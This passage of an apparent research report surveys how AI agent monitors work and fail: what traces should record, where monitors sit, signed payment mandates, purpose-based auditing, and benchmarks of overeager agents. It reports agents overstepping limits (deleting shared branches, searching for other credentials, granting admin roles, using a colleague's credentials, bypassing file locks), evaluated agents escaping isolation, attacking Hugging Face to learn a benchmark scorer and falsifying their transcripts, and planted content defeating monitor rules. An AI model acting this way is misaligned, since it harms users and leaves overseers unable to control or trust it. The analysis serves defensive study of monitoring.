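SAIN's designers could assume that nobody had tampered with the plant's sensors, but designers of agent monitors can't assume the same of the trace, because outsiders write many of the emails and web pages in it. Kekatos and colleagues took attacks that the payee and recipient rules had flagged and planted content to make the attacker's account or address look like a known one. This defeated the payee rule in 94% of cases and the recipient rule in 99%. The monitor accepted anything that looked like an entry in the right field, so the planted content did not have to mislead a language model.

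Their remedy is to accept a value as known only if it was returned in answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. Planted content doesn't meet this condition, and none of the tested evasions worked. On the original recordings, the stricter rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as the earlier ones, so only an attack aimed at the monitor could show that the earlier rules were unsound. ActGov also depends on knowing where each argument came from, so it needs the same kind of test.

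The remedy assumes that the lookup returns trustworthy data, but an attacker who controlled the tool could return a false answer. The payee rule may also have a simpler weakness. It treats anyone who has sent the user money as a known payee, and an attacker who had once paid the user a small sum would presumably appear in a genuine transaction history. The researchers also propose requiring explicit confirmation for any new payee, but this would not help if the monitor already classified the attacker as known.

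Auto mode's classifier, which receives no tool results, could not apply this remedy, because it never sees the genuine lookups either.

### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. They fall into five groups by function:

| What the monitor needs to know | Fields | Present in the attack benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who did what | Actor, tool, action | Tool and action |
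| What or whom it affected | Object, recipient | In some runs |
| Where the information came from, and whether to trust it | Source, trust domain | No trust domain |
| Whether someone approved it, and in which session | Approval number, session number | No |
| When it happened, and what it changed | Time, state before, state after | No |

The state fields are the closest equivalent to a plant's operating stage. A monitor could use them to check that an order was still unpaid before allowing a payment, without inferring this from a conversation. The session number would let a rule restrict trust to contacts the user had before the current session began.

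The software that runs an agent already has most of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should add little overhead. But an approval field stays empty if users have no chance to approve anything, and a trust label is only as reliable as the component that assigns it.

### Actions that never reach the monitor

Even a complete record of tool calls can miss much of what an agent does. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. For example, an agent may call a tool on a remote server, start a program, open a network connection directly or schedule a job to run later. A monitor can check only the paths that pass through the point where it is installed.

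The researchers compared several places to put a monitor. It can sit in a gateway between the agent and its tool servers, or in the agent's own software, where it checks calls as the software sends them to tools. It can also sit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to use files and the network.

| Where the monitor sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can read |
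|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The contents of each request |
| Gateway for remote and local tools | 3 | The contents of each request |
| The agent's own software | 5 | Tool names, arguments and the session |
| The kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and which program acted |

Whether a monitor can reach some other paths depends on how a company sets up the system. But no monitor outside the kernel can reach five of the paths, which include background processes that keep running after a tool call ends and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. Combining a gateway with the agent's own checks doesn't help, because these actions pass through neither. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in places with narrow coverage.

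The researchers tested the analysis by running the same 15 scripted actions under each arrangement while a separate sensor recorded what happened on the computer. With both a Microsoft gateway and the agent's own permission checks in place, the monitors checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a monitor in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two arrangements would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run them together.

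The test covered only four of the 15 paths, and the figures for the rest come from analysing the designs. The figures may also be too pessimistic for some products. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file-editing tools as a path that the agent's own checks miss, but auto mode sends edits outside the project to its classifier. On the other hand, "checked" means only that an action passed through the monitor, which may still have made the wrong decision.

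A monitor in the kernel also receives the least context. It may record that a program opened a file, but not which tool call led to this or what the user asked for. *Tether* reduces this problem by tracing each command separately, though it does not yet cover background processes.

### Permissions in a structured form

A monitor would have less to infer if it received the user's permission as a structured record. OAuth, the standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service, already produces such records. They usually consist of short labels called scopes, such as one for reading email. According to NHIMG's *Agent communication protocols leave authorization undefined for AI agents*, scopes are often too broad for an agent because a scope that fits one task usually covers many others.

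RFC 9396, an extension to OAuth published in 2023, lets a program specify in detail the access it requests. The program gives a type of access and can add the permitted actions, the kinds of data and where they apply. A payment request, for example, can include the amount, currency and recipient's account. If the user approves, the service can compare later calls with those details. However, each service has to define its own request types, and the standard does not determine which permissions a task requires.

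*AAP* (2026), an agent-authorisation proposal that had not become a standard by late 2026, argues that a fixed grant can't account for an agent whose behaviour changes with what it reads. A fixed grant still limits the harm the agent can do, much as a plant-wide range limits a motor, but neither limit tightens when the task reaches a stage that needs less.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further by requiring proof that someone approved the details. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions from misleading an agent, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software therefore does the checking, using signed statements called mandates.

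AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts limits for the purchase and repeats back to the user what it expects to buy.
2. The user approves the limits on a trusted screen, which ordinary code must control. This produces a signed open mandate, which also contains the agent's cryptographic key so that no other program can use it.
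3. The agent finds a suitable purchase, and the merchant signs a description of it.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase and presents it with the open one.
5. The merchant's software checks the items against the user's limits, and the payment provider's software checks the payee and the amount. Either can refuse.

In the protocol's example, the open mandate permits one pair of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200 and expires after an hour. The agent then signs a closed mandate for a pair at $199. The closed payment mandate contains a code calculated from the merchant's description, so a thief could not use it to pay for a different order. This is close to what Kekatos and colleagues wanted, an approval tied to an exact payee and amount.

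AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the payee, the amount, the payment method, the date, the total budget and how often the agent may pay. Its *Checkout Mandate*, which covers the goods, defines only two kinds of limit: a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items with quantities. Developers can add new kinds but must supply a procedure for checking each one.

### What a signature doesn't settle

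A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the mandate, but the mandate may still be wrong. One published example gives a maximum of 100.50 in a field that should hold a whole number of cents, so it could mean about $100 or about $1. An open mandate may also carry the signature of a company that provides agents instead of the user's. The merchant then has to trust that the company obtained the user's approval.

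The agent also writes the limits the user approves. If planted text has already misled the agent, the user has to notice the mistake on the trusted screen. Claude Code users approved more than nine in ten permission prompts, which suggests that many people would not read the limits closely. Once the user has approved the limits, the protocol guarantees only that they will bound the damage from a bad purchase, not that they will prevent one.

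For budgets and repeat purchases, someone also has to keep a running record that every payment company can consult, because a signed document cannot show how much the agent has spent since the user's approval. EMVCo (2026), the body that maintains the technical specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for such a record in September, with comments open until the end of the month. In October, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that merchants, card issuers and networks still did not routinely exchange information about what a consumer had authorised an agent to do.

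AP2 was at an early stage in late 2026. Google had donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The group was drawing on AP2 and a Mastercard proposal for its own specifications. In the related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), mandates apply only if both the business and the agent's platform support them, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. In July, the website-analysis company Lumar (2026) described AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified use in a live service outside Google.

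The AP2 specification leaves out how an agent determines what the user wants, how one agent passes a mandate to another, and how companies settle disputes. Auto mode does check an assignment when one agent hands it to another. AP2 also covers only purchases, so a mandate for a pair of trainers doesn't limit which emails the agent reads while looking for them.

Some purchase requests don't fit the format either. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number of tickets and the price translate directly into limits. But no standard limit covers "close to the main stage", so someone has to turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets before the user signs. If the tickets are not yet on sale, there may be nothing to list, and the merchant can require the user to come back and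 confirm the purchase in person.

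## Whether purpose can be reduced to scope

An agent asked to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage could keep to the user's limits on number and price and still choose seats behind a pillar. The purchase would break no rule and look like any other, but the user wouldn't have wanted it. Someone could then add a rule about pillars. If more rules can always close such gaps, purpose reduces to scope, and a monitor needs only a detailed enough policy. Otherwise, the monitor needs some way to judge what an action is for.

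Privacy researchers worked on this question long before companies had AI agents to monitor. European and American laws restrict the use of some personal data to particular purposes. For example, a doctor may open a patient's record to provide treatment but not to gossip, and ordinary access controls permit both. Three research groups proposed ways to tell such cases apart after the access has happened.

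### Replaying the log against a procedure

*Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) identifies a purpose with the procedure an organisation follows to achieve it. In its hospital example, treatment begins when a patient sees a general practitioner (GP), who may refer her to a cardiologist. The cardiologist reads her history, orders scans if necessary and enters a diagnosis, and the GP then prescribes treatment.

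Bob, a cardiologist, is also recruiting patients for a clinical trial. Jane, a patient, has not agreed to let the hospital use her data for research. If Bob gives the trial as his purpose, the system will show him only the records of patients who have agreed. So he enters "treatment" and opens Jane's record, which the access rules allow.

Each log entry gives the user, the action and the record, and also the task and the case, meaning one patient's course through the procedure. Software replays the entries for a case through a model of the procedure. The log doesn't show every decision, so the software keeps a list of all the points that the case could have reached and updates it after each entry. If an entry fits none of them, the software reports a violation. Writing L for the log of one case and Runs(p) for all the valid runs, finished or unfinished, of the procedure for purpose p, the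 test is

L ∈ Runs(p).

Jane's real treatment produced 16 entries, which replay correctly. Bob later looked at her record under a new case number, and that case has a single entry, in which a cardiologist reads her history. The software flags the case because treatment has to start with a GP.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on the recorded case number, so Bob could enter the number of Jane's real treatment instead. Petković and colleagues reply that this would work only if he did it alongside a legitimate access, and that he couldn't fake a whole case alone because some steps belong to other staff. An agent often carries out every step of a task itself, so this division of steps would offer less protection against a faked case. Unlogged steps, such as a phone call to a colleague, can also make the result unreliable, and a doctor may have to depart from the procedure in an emergency.

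### Asking which plan an action belongs to

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan to further that purpose. Its example is a hospital physician who also owns a private X-ray analysis practice. He sends a patient's record to his practice, and an auditor wants to know whether he did it for treatment or for profit.

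The auditor models the physician's choices as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- the states he can be in, such as having a clear X-ray
- the actions he can take
- the probability of each result of an action
- a reward for each action in each state, which measures how far it furthers the purpose
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards worth less

The value of taking action a in state s is

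Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best plan from s′ onwards. If another action in the same state has a higher value, someone planning only for this purpose would not have chosen a.

In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. The physician can make one directly from 90% of X-rays. For the rest he needs his practice's test, which succeeds 80% of the time. If the X-ray is clear, sending the record first delays the diagnosis and, with an illustrative discount factor of γ = 0.9, reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. A physician concerned only with treatment would not send it, so the auditor can conclude that he broke the rule.

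With an unclear X-ray, sending the record is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and doing nothing is worth 0. Sending it therefore fits the purpose of treatment, even when the test fails. A further check removes needless actions after the diagnosis, which carry no penalty and so don't lower the total.

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether people use the word "purpose" this way. They described a hospital whose staff may share a patient's record with an outside specialist only for treatment, and asked 187 people whether a case worker had obeyed this policy.

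| Case worker's plan | Result | Share who said that he obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Treatment succeeded | 97% |
| Treat the patient | Treatment failed | 95% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | Treatment succeeded | 24% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | Treatment failed | 17% |

Most survey respondents judged the case worker by his plan and paid little attention to the result. But they were told what the plan was, whereas an auditor has to infer a plan from actions.

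Sometimes the actions don't reveal the plan. A physician who cared only about profit would also send an unclear X-ray to his practice, so his log would match that of a physician with the right motive. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it a minor problem, because the physician is still doing the right thing, even if for the wrong reason.

This is reassuring only if the model includes everything that matters. The tests of Tether left out malicious changes to code that an agent is allowed to edit. To catch such a change, the model would have to predict what the code does. Even small models were slow to check. One with 16,250 states took about 4 to 70 minutes per audit on a laptop of the time, and an agent with a shell can reach far more states.

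The method also assumes that people plan perfectly, so it would flag someone who pursued the right purpose clumsily. A later paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, uses partially observable models, which allow for a planner who doesn't know the exact state of the world.

### Looking for a recorded reason

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, search the hospital's database for a record that explains why an employee opened a patient's file. This requires neither a procedure nor a model of planning. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. The record has to connect the patient with that employee, so an appointment with somebody else isn't enough by itself. A chain of connections may be enough, for example if Alice's appointment is with Dr Mike, who works in the same department as Dr Dave.

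Software can mine these chains, keeping each type that explains at least 1% of the accesses in the log, and an administrator then reviews the results. The rule that a payee must already appear in the user's transaction history is a similar test for agents, because an earlier transaction serves as the recorded reason.

Fabbri and LeFevre used a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 employees made 4.5 million accesses. Four basic explanations covered 90% of them: an appointment, a visit, a document the employee had written, or an earlier access by the same employee. The last accounted for most of that coverage. Among first accesses, the other three explained only about 11%.

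The main reason was missing data. An appointment record lists the doctor but not the nurses who work with her. The researchers therefore grouped employees who often opened the same files, and counted an access as explained if another member of the group had an appointment with the patient. This raised the share of all accesses explained to over 94%. If that rate held for the whole week, up to 270,000 accesses would still lack an explanation, so an unexplained access is weak evidence of misuse.

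Longer chains also explain accesses that they shouldn't. The researchers mixed random fake accesses with the real ones to see how many the software would accept. Chains with two links explained 34% of real first accesses and very few fake ones. Chains with four links, which used the groups, explained 73%, but in one configuration about a third of the accesses explained were fake. If earlier accesses also count as a reason, an employee who opens a file improperly once has a recorded reason to open it again.

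### Four cases of agents overstepping

Anthropic adapted three of the following four cases from its internal incident log and published them when it launched auto mode. The fourth comes from its later account of actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company.

- **Branches.** A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.
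- **Credentials.** An agent's login failed partway through a task. It began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens without asking.
- **Job.** Asked to "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the closest name.
- **Billing.** Someone asked for read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the whole cloud account.

The verdicts in the next two tables are this report's own analysis, based on these short descriptions without running any of the methods. The first table applies the three accounts of purpose.

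| Case | Does it fit a procedure? | Does it belong to a best plan? | Is there a recorded reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Yes, unless the procedure treats shared branches separately | Only if the user wanted the shared branches gone | For branches that the user created |
| Credentials | No | Probably | No, unless the user owns the credentials |
| Job | Yes | No, if it was the wrong job | Only if the job belongs to the user |
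| Billing | Yes, if the procedure says only "grant access" | Yes | For billing, but not for the rest of the account |

The credentials case shows most clearly that purpose and scope differ. The search was a sensible step towards finishing the task, and may have been the best one available. Asking the user would have delayed the result, and the discount factor lowers the value of later results. Under the planning account, the search would therefore count as being for the user's purpose. The same holds for overeager actions in general, so a monitor that checked only whether an action served the purpose would approve many of the actions it is most important to stop.

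The billing case shows a similar gap. An administrative role lets someone read the bills just as well as a read-only role does, so the two have equal value in the model. The check for needless actions doesn't help, because the agent grants one role in either case. An auditor could add a penalty for unnecessary permissions, but that would be a scope rule written as a number.

The second table shows which of the three kinds of agent monitor would catch each case.

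| Case | Written scope rule | Rule mined from past runs | Model that reads the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | Yes, if deleting shared branches needs approval | Only if earlier clean-ups left shared branches alone | Probably, since the request doesn't mention shared branches |
| Credentials | Yes, if the agent may use only the credentials issued for the task | Probably, if such searches were rare | Yes, since the request doesn't cover other credentials |
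| Job | Yes, if the job belongs to someone else | No, since looking up a job and cancelling it is normal | Partly, since it can tell that the user named no job |
| Billing | Yes, if the role may not exceed the request | Only if administrative roles were rare | Yes, since the request says "read-only" |

Written rules could catch all four, and most of those rules would apply to many tasks. None requires working out what the user ultimately wanted. For the billing rule, a person or a model must first extract the words "read-only" from the request, but ordinary software can then compare the two roles.

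Rules mined from past runs do worst because three of the agents took a common kind of action, but on the wrong target or with too much power. These rules would help most with the search for credentials, where the action itself was unusual.

Reading the request works well for the cases in the table, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate what auto mode should block. In practice, most of the misses Anthropic has examined came from misreading what the user had consented to. That mistake is easy to make in the branches case, because the user did ask for branches to be removed.

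No approach catches the error in one version of the job case, where the user owns two jobs with similar names and the agent cancels the wrong one. Only the user knows which job she meant. The cancellation satisfies an ownership rule, follows the usual sequence of calls, fits the words of the request, is a normal step in the procedure and has a recorded reason.

Even without information about her purpose, a monitor that receives the list of jobs can detect that two of them match "my job" and make the agent ask which one she means. Auto mode's classifier can't detect when this is necessary, because it doesn't receive the list.

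### A familiar action against the wrong target

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days.

The agents were taking a benchmark called ExploitGym, which requires them to break into an assigned program through a specified flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

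Hacking was the assigned task, so a monitor that had learned from earlier runs which kinds of action were normal would have had little basis for flagging more of it. The target, however, was out of scope. A list of permitted targets would have been enough to show this without any judgement about purpose, and the agents' assignments recorded no reason to attack Hugging Face.

Here the planning account depends on how the auditor defines the purpose. Attacking Hugging Face could be part of a good plan if the purpose was to obtain a passing score, but if the purpose was to measure whether agents could exploit the assigned programs, the attack did nothing to further it. The auditor has to choose between these definitions before applying the mathematics.

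METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks. The difficulty was enforcing the scope rather than understanding it, since OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents had left a gap.

The incident also affects any method that works from logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. That figure is approximate, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warns that these agents were often unreliable. All three accounts of purpose assume an accurate log, and Petković and colleagues state that organisations must protect their logs from tampering.

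### Measuring overeager actions

Benchmarks of overeager behaviour are recent. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026) placed only one paper in this category, the study by Qu and colleagues that includes the directory-tidying task. Their full benchmark has 500 scenarios, and they used it for about 7,500 runs with four coding products and six models.

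Each scenario contains traps, such as the old-looking backup of live credentials, and a run counts as overeager if the agent falls into at least one. Before accepting a scenario, the researchers tried it with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. If T is the set of traps that a script falls into, they required

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager),

with at least one trap that caught the overeager script and not the cautious one. This removes scenarios that couldn't distinguish careful behaviour from careless behaviour. It must also be possible to finish each task without falling into any trap.

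Three of the products, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. The fourth, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. The researchers switched permission checks off, so the rates measure how much overstepping a monitor would have to deal with, not how well a monitor performs.

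When Qu and colleagues removed the explicit statement of scope, the rate rose by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they compared across products. They treat this as a warning to benchmark designers, because an agent that has been told its limits no longer has to infer them. The result is also evidence that a written scope can substitute for much of an agent's understanding of the user's purpose.

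*SNARE* (2026) extends this work with a pool of 1,000 scenarios covering 24 types of overeager behaviour. It includes 10,000 runs across four agent products, each with five models. Qu and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed scenarios, whereas *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to draw out overeager behaviour. The rates of overeager behaviour it reports would therefore be a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

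Artificial scenarios have another drawback, which is that a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from real coding sessions. They cut each session at a natural point and had a second model continue it for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the results of tool calls. They used 100 sessions, three agent models and three situations, which gives 900 tests:

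- The agent's login fails while it is submitting code, and a colleague's valid credentials are in a nearby file.
- The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked.
- The user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow, and never requests a change.

The continuations were about as realistic as the originals. When another model compared sessions with unrelated real ones, it judged the continuations more realistic in 42% of comparisons, the originals in 43%, and tests written from scratch in 29%. No agent said outright that it was in a test, although five of the 900 transcripts contained some suspicion.

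A judging model scored overeagerness from 1 to 10. The averages were low, at 1.53 for Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and about seven in ten tests received the minimum score. The agents used the colleague's credentials in only 1% to 6% of sessions, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro misused the credentials most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got round the file lock most often, and Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions at about twice the rate of the next model.

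How often an agent overstepped was a poor guide to how serious its actions were. In one combination of model and situation, the agent showed the behaviour the researchers were looking for in 94 of 100 sessions. Yet Lim and Neo's figures imply an average severity score below 2 for every combination. A rule against that behaviour would have stopped many actions that the judge considered minor. Scope rules can therefore also fail in the opposite way from the concert ticket example, by forbidding actions that a user would hardly mind.

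Lim and Neo also added a written ban on bypassing file protections to the project's instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped bypassing the protections. Kimi K3 continued, so for that model a monitor would need to enforce the ban.
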